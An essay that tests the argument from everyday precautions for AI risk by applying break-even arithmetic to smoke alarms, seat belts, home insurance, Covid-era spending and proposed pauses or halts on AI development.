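# Cheap everyday precautions and costly AI precautions: how far the comparison holds

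## The argument from everyday precautions, and the arithmetic behind it

The argument from everyday precautions is a common case for taking more care over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People fit smoke alarms, wear seat belts and pay for home insurance, though few of them will ever have a serious fire or crash, and hardly anyone calls them irrational. Proponents argue that people should likewise pay to guard against an AI catastrophe, even if they think one unlikely. An AI catastrophe here means AI causing the death of most or all people, or a permanent loss of human control. Many fears of such a catastrophe concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

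The difficulty with the argument is that AI precautions could require much greater sacrifices than everyday ones. A smoke alarm costs a few dollars, and a seat belt takes a few seconds to fasten. Slowing or stopping AI could delay cures, hold back economic growth or use up a country's lead over a rival (the number of months the rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability). Whether the argument still holds despite this difference depends on some short arithmetic, which people who make it often leave out.

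### How people put the argument

Lewis (2023) gives one of the more careful versions of this argument in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He was answering people who dismiss work on AI risk as a "Pascal's mugging", after the thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and offers an astronomical payoff that he almost certainly cannot deliver. Lewis replied that people already take ordinary precautions against very unlikely events. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than one in a million flights. Airlines still fit a second engine and train their pilots in simulators for engine failure. Astronomers look for dangerous asteroids, although he puts the rate of planet-killing collisions at somewhere between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis concludes that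 a risk of one in a million or more is nothing like a Pascal's mugging.

Lewis's conclusion is modest. He grants that people may over-insure, and that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two a year. But he objects to dismissing a small risk without multiplying its probability by the harm it would do.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post from the blog Thing of Things, goes further. Its author, if pressed, would guess that there is a 1% chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years. The author calls preparing for a risk of that size "common sense" and argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will kill everyone justifies heavy regulation, but doesn't say what the regulation would cost.

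The mathematician Olle Häggström does acknowledge that AI precautions may mean giving up benefits. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. He concedes that saving five minutes is trivial beside the good GPT-5 might do. But he argues that the number of lives at risk also grows, from four to eight billion, so Altman has even more reason for restraint than the driver.

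That last step overlooks the benefits of AI, which the eight billion people in danger would also share. Each person still stands to lose one life, as in the taxi, but the precaution now means giving up whatever advanced AI would have brought them, rather than five minutes. At equal odds, the AI precaution is therefore less worthwhile than waiting for the bridge, unless one also counts the people who would have been born later. Häggström has sympathy for counting them but calls it "an impractical detour".

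He also reports the clearest published objection based on what AI precautions would give up. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Aaronson thought the hope of AI rescuing us was worth that much risk because so much else threatens humanity. On this view, going without advanced AI is unlike buying an alarm because it means giving up a possible rescue.

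### The break-even rule

Call everything a precaution costs its premium, including the benefits people give up and any new risks the precaution itself creates. Its risk reduction is the fall in the probability of the loss that it brings about, in percentage points. The precaution pays when

$$\text{risk reduction} \times \text{loss} > \text{premium}$$

and the break-even is the risk reduction at which the two sides are equal, which is the premium divided by the loss. (Home insurance needs a different sum, because it pays money after a fire and leaves the probability of the fire where it was.)

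To apply the rule to deaths, we have to express the loss in money. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, the amount they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. This figure converts small changes in risk into money and does not price any particular person's life. If a precaution lowers the risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, it prevents one expected death, and regulators count the benefit as $10 million, or $1,000 per person.

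According to *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a Secular Solstice speech on AI safety, the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey is about one in a hundred million, but a seat belt is still worth wearing. If every such crash were fatal and the belt always worked, wearing it would be worth ten cents a trip, valuing a life at $10 million. Fastening it takes two or three seconds, which costs two or three cents for someone who values an hour at $36, so fastening it is worthwhile. A belt that took five minutes to fasten would cost $3 a trip, thirty times its benefit, at the same crash risk. In Häggström's taxi example, waiting five minutes also costs $3, but it removes a 1% chance of death, which is worth $100,000 per person.

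At $10 million per statistical life, an AI precaution that cuts everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage point, or one in a thousand, is worth $10,000 a person. That is about 12% of US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is roughly $85,000. A premium of 2% of GDP per person, or $1,700, breaks even if the precaution cuts the risk by 0.017 percentage points, since $1,700 divided by $10 million is 0.00017.

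| Cut in everyone's risk of death | Worth per person | Share of US GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | $100 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 points | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.017 points | $1,700 | 2% |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 | 12% |
| 1 point | $100,000 | 118% |

The method is less reliable towards the bottom of the table, where the sums exceed a year's income and an exchange rate meant for small risks may no longer hold. The period also matters, since a premium of 2% of GDP every year for ten years comes to $17,000, ignoring growth and discounting, and would need to cut the risk by 0.17 percentage points to be worthwhile. Risks also accumulate. Häggström points out that someone who accepts a 2% chance of extinction for one model release will presumably accept it for the next, and after 35 releases the chance of survival is below 50%.

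Still, 0.017 points is a small reduction to require, and the everyday argument is strongest here. If someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, the precaution needs to remove only about one part in 600 of it. At a risk of 1% it must remove about a sixtieth, and at 0.1% about a sixth. Only a person who puts the whole risk below 0.017% can reject every precaution at that price without asking how well it works. Aaronson's 2% implies a far larger premium. If stopping AI removed the whole risk, he would be valuing what people give up by stopping at two points of extinction risk, or $200,000 a person at the regulators' rate.

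The premium should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes, but a common mistake is to compare it with the whole expected loss. At a 10% risk of death, the expected loss is $1 million a person, which makes a $1,700 premium look small. But if the precaution only lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99%, each person pays $1,700 for $1,000 worth of safety. The Thing of Things post goes from a 1% risk to heavy regulation without estimating how much of that risk the regulation would remove.

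Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the point about individual effort. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a high one does not answer the charge of mugging, because what counts is the chance that one's own action averts the catastrophe. (Thornley thinks that chance is respectable, given how few steps separate an ordinary person from the people who run governments and AI companies.)

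A related mistake is to confuse noticing a risk with paying to remove it. The philosopher Huw Price endorses the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. By the break-even rule, removing a one-in-ten-million risk of death is worth $1 a person. Across eight billion people that would fund a good deal of research, even at a much lower value per life than the American one, but it would not justify a slowdown that cost the average person more than $1.

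### When the premium is large

Bad estimates do little harm when a precaution is cheap. A $20 alarm breaks even if it cuts one person's risk of death by two in a million, and a buyer who never needs it has lost $20. AI precautions that cost $10,000 a person must cut each person's risk by one in a thousand to break even, and if they achieve nothing, the United States loses about $3.4 trillion.

Nobody has accident records from which to read off the effect of an AI precaution, so the estimates rest on chains of judgement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets one out. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks for four probabilities:

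- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: even so, existing defences will hold.

The risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

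If A is 50%, B and C are 10% each and D is 90%, figures chosen only for illustration, the risk is 0.95%. A precaution that halves the chance of the defences failing then cuts the risk by 0.475 percentage points. If a catastrophe kills everyone, that reduction is worth $47,500 a person, far more than a premium of $10,000. If D is 99% instead, the same precaution cuts the risk by only 0.0475 points, which is worth $4,750, so it costs more than twice what it is worth. Two people who both call themselves confident in our defences could differ that much about D.

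Errors matter less when the estimated benefit is far from the break-even point. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks a precaution would halve it could overstate its effect fiftyfold and still be right to pay $10,000 for it. But they have to defend the ten-percentage-point reduction as well as the 20% risk.

A precaution may also cause deaths. Suppose a slowdown costs 2% of GDP and, by delaying medical treatments, raises the average person's risk of death by 0.05 percentage points. That adds $5,000 to the $1,700, and the break-even rises about fourfold, to 0.067 points. A precaution could even increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Bengio answers the objection, among others, that limiting access to superhuman AI would leave fewer safe systems to fight a rogue one. He replies that only systems nobody has shown to be safe need limits, but he accepts that there are trade-offs and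 wants people to weigh the pros and cons of any preventive measure.

Other people's behaviour can matter as much as the estimates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a house-fire story to discuss AI systems that design their own, better successors. Two tenants who like candles share a duplex that the builders may have made from extremely flammable materials. If they did, one tenant's candles will burn down both apartments. Set the pleasure of one's own candles at 1 and the expected damage from fire at *r*. A tenant living alone should light candles if *r* is 3/4 but not if it is 3/2. If a neighbour lights candles anyway, the tenant should light them even at 3/2, because abstaining gives up the pleasure without reducing the risk. The tenant ends up at −3/2 by abstaining and −1/2 by joining in. If both abstain, each ends up at 0, which is better than if both light candles,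 and Conitzer thinks they ought to be able to agree to abstain. He also worries that the story makes the risks of self-improving AI sound better understood than they are.

Häggström and Price both think such ignorance favours caution. Häggström says AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Price says wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do so much harm that those who want to dismiss it need a much stronger case than those who don't. That seems right for cheap precautions, but for expensive ones Price's own illustration, taken from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is less one-sided than his conclusion. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is worse, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. The burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake does, and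 a false alarm also does serious harm when the precaution is expensive.

### Pause, pacing and halt

A pause is a temporary stop to some or all work on more capable AI. In March 2023, many leading AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability by rule, without necessarily stopping it. For example, a rule could cap how much computing power developers may add to their training runs each year.

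A halt is a stop that governments enforce across countries for many years or without a fixed end. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate about that call, the ban would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public buy-in. Neither condition has a date, so the ban would be a halt if governments enforced it internationally.

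The same four questions apply to a smoke alarm and to any of these measures: what does it cost, how much risk does it remove, who pays, and can people undo it? The break-even rule uses the answers to the first two.

The third matters because an alarm protects the householder who buys it, whereas a halt might fall hardest on patients waiting for treatments that AI would have helped to find. Häggström complains that Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. He also recognizes that giving everyone a veto would block any project that affects many people, including a worldwide halt.

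A householder can undo the precaution by taking the alarm down. Governments can lift a pause in AI development, but that does not bring back anyone who died waiting for a delayed cure, and a country that has lost its lead may not regain it. Extinction is also permanent, which is a reason to accept some losses from delay while the evidence improves, and to accept them more readily for a measure that people can drop if the evidence turns out reassuring.

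## Smoke alarms, seat belts and home insurance

Researchers have decades of data from fires and crashes on how well smoke alarms and seat belts work, and both are worth their cost on almost any reading of that evidence. Home insurance supports the argument from everyday precautions less strongly, because it doesn't prevent losses.

### Smoke alarms

A basic battery-powered alarm costs about $20 in the United States. The National Fire Protection Association, a nonprofit that publishes fire codes, advises households to test each alarm once a month and replace it after ten years. If each test takes half a minute, ten years of testing takes an hour. For someone who values their time at $36 an hour, the total cost is about $56, most of it for testing.

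The NFPA's latest estimate is that working smoke alarms lower the risk of dying in a home fire by 60% (Firehouse, *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week*, 2024). *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), an earlier edition of the NFPA's report, shows how it calculates such a figure. In 2012–2016, there were 5.7 deaths per 1,000 reported fires in homes where an alarm sounded, which is 54% lower than the rate of 12.3 in homes where there was no alarm or the alarm failed.

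Fire departments attended about 355,400 home fires a year in that period, roughly one for every 350 households. If a working alarm really prevents 6.6 deaths per 1,000 fires, it prevents about 19 deaths a year per million households. At $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $190 a year to each household, or $1,900 over the life of the alarm, compared with a premium of $56.

But homes with working alarms differ from other homes in more than their alarms. In Ahrens's figures, about 440 people a year died in 25,700 fires where an alarm should have sounded and didn't. That is 17 deaths per 1,000 fires, compared with about 11 in homes with no alarm at all. A failed alarm can make a fire deadlier only if people rely on it and wait for its warning. It seems more likely that homes where nobody has replaced the battery tend to have other dangers too.

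Similarly, homes with hardwired alarms had 3.6 deaths per 1,000 fires, compared with 8.4 in homes with battery alarms. Hardwired alarms are more reliable, sounding in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 81% for battery alarms. But that gap looks too small to explain a death rate less than half as high. Codes have long required hardwired alarms in new construction, so many of the homes that have them are newer and may be safer in other ways.

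The fires in the records are also not a representative sample. In apartment blocks, monitored systems often call out the fire department automatically, so the records include many minor fires in which an alarm sounded and nobody was in much danger. This makes alarms look more effective than they are. But people deal with about 97% of home fires without calling the fire department, so the records miss cases where an alarm lets someone put out a burning pan before the fire spreads. Those omissions lead to underestimates of how much alarms help.

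These missing successes might explain why two measures of fire deaths moved in opposite directions. US home fire deaths fell from about 5,200 in 1980 to 2,700 in 2018, while alarms became almost universal. Yet according to NFPA's *Home Structure Fires*, deaths per 1,000 reported fires in one- and two-family houses were 21% higher in 2018 than in 1980. If alarms mainly helped people escape reported fires, that rate should have fallen. Perhaps alarms mostly help people stop small fires before they grow into reported ones, or perhaps fires became rarer for other reasons, such as the decline of smoking, and alarms deserve less of the credit.

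This uncertainty hardly affects the case for buying alarms. Even if they cause only a tenth of the difference in death rates, they are still worth $190 over ten years, more than three times their cost.

### When people buy alarms but don't maintain them

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties, because chance decides who gets the alarms. *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms* (DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) reports one from inner London. The researchers paired 40 deprived electoral wards by level of deprivation, and a statistician randomly chose one ward from each pair to receive a smoke alarm programme, while the other received nothing. The programme gave out 20,050 alarms door to door, mainly to council tenants and to households with children or elderly people. It also supplied batteries, fittings and leaflets in several languages,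 offered free installation, and sent a postcard a year later reminding households to change the battery.

Over the next two years, the researchers found no benefit. The rate of fire injuries was 1.3 times as high in the wards that got alarms as in those that didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9. For hospital admissions and deaths the ratio was also 1.3, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.3, so the trial could have missed a useful reduction in the most serious injuries.

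Home visits provided the likely explanation. Between 12 and 18 months after the giveaway, a researcher who didn't know which wards had received alarms inspected a random sample of council homes. In the wards that got alarms, 16% of these homes had a working one, compared with 17% in the other wards. The giveaway doesn't seem to have increased the number of working alarms, so the trial can't settle whether working alarms save lives. It does show that people can pay for a precaution and get no reduction in risk.

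An earlier giveaway in Oklahoma City had looked far more successful. Serious fire injuries fell by 80% in the area that got alarms and rose by 8% in the rest of the city. But the area was high-risk rather than randomly chosen, and an unusually high injury rate tends to fall by itself. DiGuiseppi and colleagues think this may account for part of the drop. They also suspect that London tenants were less likely to put their alarms up and keep them working. Some may have lacked tools or worried about their landlord's reaction, and in small flats the alarms may have gone off whenever someone cooked.

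Installed alarms often stop working. In 2011 and 2012, Dallas firefighters revisited homes that had received alarms with long-life lithium batteries over the previous decade. Ahrens reports that 84% of the alarms were working in homes visited in the second year after installation, 55% in the fourth, 27% in the sixth and 22% in the tenth. Nationally, when an alarm fails in a fire that should have set it off, 43% of failures are caused by a missing or disconnected battery and another 25% by a dead one.

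People often disconnect smoke alarms because of false alarms. In a 2010 poll of people whose alarm had gone off, 63% said the last occasion involved normal cooking, smoking or steam, and only 5% said it had alerted them to a real fire. In the more recent federal survey that Firehouse describes, 99% of US households reported having an alarm, and a third said they never test theirs.

Programmes that install the alarm in people's homes seem to do better. *Interventions for Preventing Residential Fires in Vulnerable Neighbourhoods and Indigenous Communities*, a systematic review, concludes that combining measures such as installation with fire-safety education brings greater benefits. The American Red Cross has installed about 3.2 million alarms since 2014, and Lord, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Prevention in the Home*, credit its campaign with saving 2,479 lives.

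That total looks high. At the NFPA's death rates, 3.2 million alarms would prevent about 600 deaths even if each went to a different household and worked for ten years. The Red Cross concentrates on at-risk neighbourhoods, which may explain some of the gap, but the total may also include people who would have escaped anyway.

An AI precaution could fail in the way the London giveaway did. Suppose governments cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Developers who obey the cap give up computing power from the first day. But if nobody inspects the data centres, the least careful developers may ignore the cap, and it may remove very little of the risk.

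### Seat belts

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that wearing a seat belt in the front seat of a car cuts the risk of fatal injury by 45%. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017 and would have saved another 2,549 if everyone had worn one. The National Safety Council's *Seat Belts* gives a total of 374,276 lives saved from 1975 to 2017, the last year with an estimate.

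As with alarms, simply comparing people who wear seat belts with people who don't would exaggerate the effect of belts. According to CDC's *Facts About Seat Belt Use*, at least 90% of Americans wore belts in 2022. Yet about half of the people who die in passenger vehicles are unbelted. If belts explained the whole difference, an unbelted person would be about nine times as likely to die as a belted one, but a 45% reduction in the risk of death makes them only 1.8 times as likely. People who don't buckle up also tend to have more crashes, and worse ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car, who go through the same crash.

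Seat belts saved about 4.6 lives per 100,000 Americans in 2017, a benefit worth $460 a person. Buckling up four times a day, at three cents a time, comes to about $44 a year. Leaving aside the price of the belt itself, the benefit is about ten times that amount. The person who buckles up is also the person protected, and anyone who changes their mind can unfasten the belt.

Americans did not always treat the effort of buckling up as trivial. In the early 1970s, carmakers fitted reminders that went off when people left their belts unfastened. Some drivers got around them by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, and others knotted it so that it couldn't retract. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA then required every new car of the 1974 model year to have an ignition interlock, starting on August 15, 1973. The car would start only if the driver was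 in the seat and the belts were either latched or more than four inches out of their normal resting position. A warning also sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The public hated the interlock. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who co-wrote a history of US car safety regulation, says Congress received more letters complaining about it than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired. Congress banned the interlock in October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect.

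The ban was part of a law otherwise meant to make roads safer. Ford (1974), in *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments*, said the law renewed the nation's commitment to highway safety and noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before. The ban, still in the U.S. Code (2009) 35 years later, prevented any safety standard from requiring an interlock or letting a manufacturer comply by fitting one. Congress also limited the reminder buzzer to the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. It lifted that limit in 2012, but NHTSA still may not require an interlock under the wording in force in late 2024 (U.S. Code, *Nonuse of safety belts*).

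Fastening a seat belt took about as long in 1974 as it does now. The interlock added the annoyance of a car that wouldn't start until the belts were fastened, and many people resented being forced to wear them, but both burdens were far smaller than the value of the lives at stake. Fierce opposition to a precaution is therefore poor evidence that it imposes a large burden, and people who want AI precautions can fairly point this out.

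Past resistance to seat belts doesn't show that opponents of AI precautions are making the same mistake. We can say that wearing a seat belt takes trivial effort for the benefit because someone has timed how long buckling takes and counted the deaths. Nobody has comparable figures for a pause in AI development. The seat-belt interlock is also a convenient example, because seat belts turned out to work very well. People have also fought plenty of rules that turned out not to be worth the trouble.

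### What other life-saving measures cost

Smoke alarms and seat belts are good bargains, which is partly why people choose them as examples. Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995) show how unusual such bargains can be in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*. They gathered published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. They counted as a measure any behaviour or technology that lowers the probability of premature death in a particular group.

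The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

If a typical person whose death a measure prevents has 40 years left to live, a value of $10 million per statistical life comes to $250,000 per life-year. A measure passes the break-even rule if it costs less than that. Prices have roughly doubled since the early 1990s, so the median measure would cost about $90,000 per life-year today and pass easily. The median toxin control would cost about $6 million per life-year, more than twenty times the limit.

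NCPA, a free-market think tank, gives an example from related research on the cost of saving lives. Plants that refine phosphorus emit small amounts of radioactive material, and controlling those emissions cost $2.8 million a year. The controls would save at most one life a decade, so they cost about $5.4 million per year of life saved. A defender of that rule could also have pointed out that people sensibly buy smoke alarms, but that would not have shown whether the rule was worth its cost.

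Estimates like these vary in quality, and a measure may have benefits besides the years of life it saves. But even if many of the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the range is still enormous. Knowing that a measure would save lives is very little help in judging whether its price is reasonable, so an AI precaution needs its own estimate.

### How much a household should pay for insurance

Home insurance seems to give advocates of AI precautions an argument that smoke alarms and seat belts don't. People buy it even though, on average, they pay in more than they get back. If that is reasonable, it may also be reasonable to pay more for an AI precaution than the expected loss it prevents.

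Suppose a household has total wealth of $400,000, including its house, and a 1-in-300 chance each year of a fire that destroys $300,000 of it. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, which economists call the fair premium. An insurer charges more than this to cover its own costs. The household should be willing to pay more than the fair premium to the extent that losing a dollar is worse for it when it is poorer.

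A common assumption is logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth improves a person's life by the same amount. A dollar then matters four times as much to someone with $100,000 as to someone with $400,000. The most the household should pay is the premium $P$ at which it is equally well off with and without insurance:

$$\ln(400{,}000 - P) = \frac{299}{300}\ln(400{,}000) + \frac{1}{300}\ln(100{,}000)$$

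The left side is the household's utility if it insures, since it then has the same wealth whether or not there is a fire. The right side is its expected utility if it doesn't. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = 400{,}000 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/300}\right) \approx 1{,}840$$

The household should pay up to about $1,840 to cover an expected loss of $1,000. The extra $840 is the value of not bearing the risk.

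Richer households have less reason to pay extra for insurance. A household with $3 million in wealth should pay a premium of up to about $1,050 to cover the same possible loss. A household with $310,000, which would have only $10,000 left after the fire, should pay up to about $3,530.

### What households do when premiums rise

US home insurance has become much more expensive. *A Premium Crisis*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, reports that premiums rose by 41.4% from 2020 to 2024, while consumer prices rose by 22.5%. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of homeowners said their premiums had risen over the last few years, and 42% said they had risen a lot. Increases may be slowing. In another survey, *What changed in home insurance from 2025 to 2026?* (2026), 32% of homeowners reported no increase in the past year, up from 20% in 2025.

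Some households respond by buying less cover. InsuranceNewsNet's *When insurance payments rival the mortgage* reports that 48% of owners were considering a cheaper grade of policy or a higher deductible, which is the part of a loss the owner pays before the insurer pays anything. The uninsured share of homes rose from 7.4% in 2019 to 13.6% in 2023, according to *Mapping an Uninsurable Country*, a project of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

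Other estimates are lower. The Consumer Federation of America puts the share of uninsured homeowners at 7.4%, or more than six million, according to Audacy's *More homeowners are dropping their insurance*. A Federal Reserve survey described in *How many homeowners are uninsured in the U.S.?* found 7%. The near-doubling in NRDC's figures may therefore be partly due to how people count uninsured homes. Not every uninsured owner chose to go without insurance. Insurers have dropped customers in areas prone to hurricanes and wildfires, and the problem has since spread to the middle of the country, according to OPB's *Home insurance is getting more expensive across the U.S* (2025).

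Dropping cover can be sensible. If the household in the example pays $1,500 and its premium rises by 41.4%, it will owe about $2,120, more than the $1,840 the insurance is worth to it. But if the premium rose because fires became 41.4% more likely, the insurance is now worth about $2,600, and the household should keep it. Owners may find it hard to tell which has happened. In Pew's survey, the reasons they gave most often for higher premiums were that insurers wanted to make more money and that repairs and rebuilding cost more.

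In the Federal Reserve survey, almost 30% of homeowners with a family income of $25,000 or less had no insurance, compared with 2% of those with $100,000 or more. The formula doesn't predict this pattern, since a household with little wealth besides its house should value insurance the most. Poorer owners probably go without because they can't find the cash. A premium of $3,530 would take 14% of a $25,000 income, and they can't use part of the house to pay it.

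Many people who keep their home insurance have little choice. Lenders typically require it of anyone with a mortgage, and if an owner lets a policy lapse, the lender may buy one and bill them for it. Home insurance is therefore only partial evidence that ordinary people willingly pay to guard against unlikely disasters, since some do so willingly but others are meeting the terms of a loan.

### Why insurance is different from prevention

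People who compare AI precautions with insurance often miss a distinction that the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew in 1972. Market insurance pays money after a loss but doesn't change the probability of the loss. Self-protection lowers that probability, and self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler does when it confines a fire to one room. Smoke alarms and seat belts are self-protection against death, although they don't prevent the fire or the crash.

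Insurance and prevention can work together. If a household halves its chance of a fire, its fair premium falls from $1,000 to $500, so an insurer that gives discounts to careful customers gives them a reason to be careful. If the insurer can't tell who is careful, an insured household has less reason to take precautions. Many homeowners buy insurance but neglect prevention. InsuranceNewsNet reports that more than half of homeowners spent nothing in the past year on modifications to protect their homes from damage.

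People who dislike risk enough to insure their houses won't necessarily spend more on prevention too. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that a more risk-averse person will spend more on self-insurance, but not necessarily more on self-protection.

The reason is that self-protection can fail. If the house burns down anyway, the owner has lost both the house and the money spent on preventing the fire, just when they need money most. Self-protection therefore makes the worst outcome less likely but slightly worse. Insurance makes that outcome less bad, because it pays out when the owner is poorest.

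Suppose the household with $400,000 can't buy insurance but can pay for a measure that lowers its chance of losing $300,000 by ten percentage points. The expected saving is $30,000 whatever the starting chance, and that is the most a household indifferent to risk would pay. A household with logarithmic utility, which dislikes risk, would pay an amount that depends on the starting chance.

| Chance of the loss, before and after | Most a person indifferent to risk would pay | Most a person with logarithmic utility would pay |
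|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0% | $30,000 | $51,800 |
| 20% to 10% | $30,000 | $38,200 |
| 50% to 40% | $30,000 | $22,800 |
| 90% to 80% | $30,000 | $15,100 |

When the measure removes the risk completely, it works much like full insurance, and a risk-averse person pays far more for it than a risk-neutral one. When the loss will probably happen anyway, the risk-averse person pays only half as much as the risk-neutral one. For small reductions in risk in this example, the risk-averse person pays more if the chance of the loss is below about 28% and less if it is above. Hofmann, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, finds the same kind of threshold in a model in which people can also save. In that model, the more risk-averse person chooses more self-protection only if the probability of the loss is small enough.

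For ordinary household risks, disliking risk makes prevention more worthwhile. The same household would pay about $920 to cut its chance of a fire from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600, although the expected saving is $500.

A pause in AI development is self-protection. It would not compensate anyone after an AI catastrophe, and no insurer could either if most people were dead. A person can therefore consistently be willing to pay $1,840 to insure a house against an expected loss of $1,000 but refuse to pay more for a pause than the expected loss it prevents. The fact that people insure their houses also doesn't show how much a pause would reduce the risk.

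A pause also gives people time to learn more about the danger. Courbage, Peter and colleagues, in *Prevention and Precaution*, reserve the word "precaution" for measures taken when people have limited information and may get more later. The chance to learn more could be a good reason for a pause, but it isn't a reason to insure a house against fire, because the odds of a fire are already well known.

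The table concerns the loss of money, and money can't replace a life. Cook and Graham noted that economists had worked out the demand for insurance and self-protection for things with a market price, but had no similar theory for irreplaceable things. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result may therefore not apply to an AI catastrophe. If it did, it would be especially awkward for people who think a catastrophe is likely. For someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks a pause would lower it to 80%, the last row of the table suggests that disliking risk is a reason to pay less for the pause.

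The difference matters here because someone who expects to die in an AI catastrophe has less reason to worry that a precaution will leave them poorer afterwards. But a failed pause would still make their life worse before the catastrophe. If it delayed new medical treatments for five years and everyone died in the sixth, sick people would have spent their last years without those treatments. And if the catastrophe were a permanent loss of control that most people survived, the survivors would have to live through it without whatever they had given up for the pause.

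## Covid-19 restrictions as a yardstick for spending against AI risk

Americans gave up far more to avoid Covid-19 than they spend on smoke alarms or seat belts. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses that loss as a guide to spending against AI risk. He says the United States "spent" about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, against a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Since many experts put AI risk at 0.3% or more, he suggests a comparable investment could be worthwhile.

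At today's incomes, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 a person, a cost that breaks even if it lowers the average person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points. That is about 112,000 deaths prevented in a population of 330 million. People's caution may well have prevented more than that, but Jones's comparison doesn't estimate how many, and his 0.3% is roughly the share of people who died despite the caution. Covid also killed mainly older people, so the break-even point would be higher if we counted years of life instead of lives.

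Jones is cautious about the analogy, noting that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. *Impact of COVID-19 Containment Measures on Unemployment* reports their estimate as 41% of consumption for an assumed rate of 0.81%. If those estimates are roughly right, the 4% is a poor guide to the most that people would have paid.

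### How much of the loss came from government orders

The 4% would be a better guide to AI policy if a government had weighed it against the risk and accepted it, but most of it seems to have come from people choosing to stay at home. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used cellphone location data to count customers' visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March 1 and May 16, 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explain only 7 of those points.

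The effects of orders and fear are hard to separate, because a local outbreak both frightens customers and leads officials to issue orders. In a simple comparison of places and weeks with and without an order, orders seem to cut visits by more than half. Goolsbee and Syverson instead compared businesses in the same commuting zone (a group of counties that share a local economy) but under different rules. Illinois, for example, told people to shelter in place on March 20, while Wisconsin waited until the following week. In the Quad Cities, which straddle the Mississippi, the Illinois towns were under an order and the Iowa towns never were. Visits fell sharply on both sides of these borders, and the drop was only about a tenth larger on the side with the order.

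Other patterns in the data suggest that people were acting out of fear of infection. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more Covid deaths. Customers particularly avoided crowded places. By the week of April 12, visits were down 70% at the largest fifth of businesses in each industry and 45% at the smallest fifth, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020). When governments lifted their orders, activity rose by only about 5%, so repealing the rules did little to undo the economic cost.

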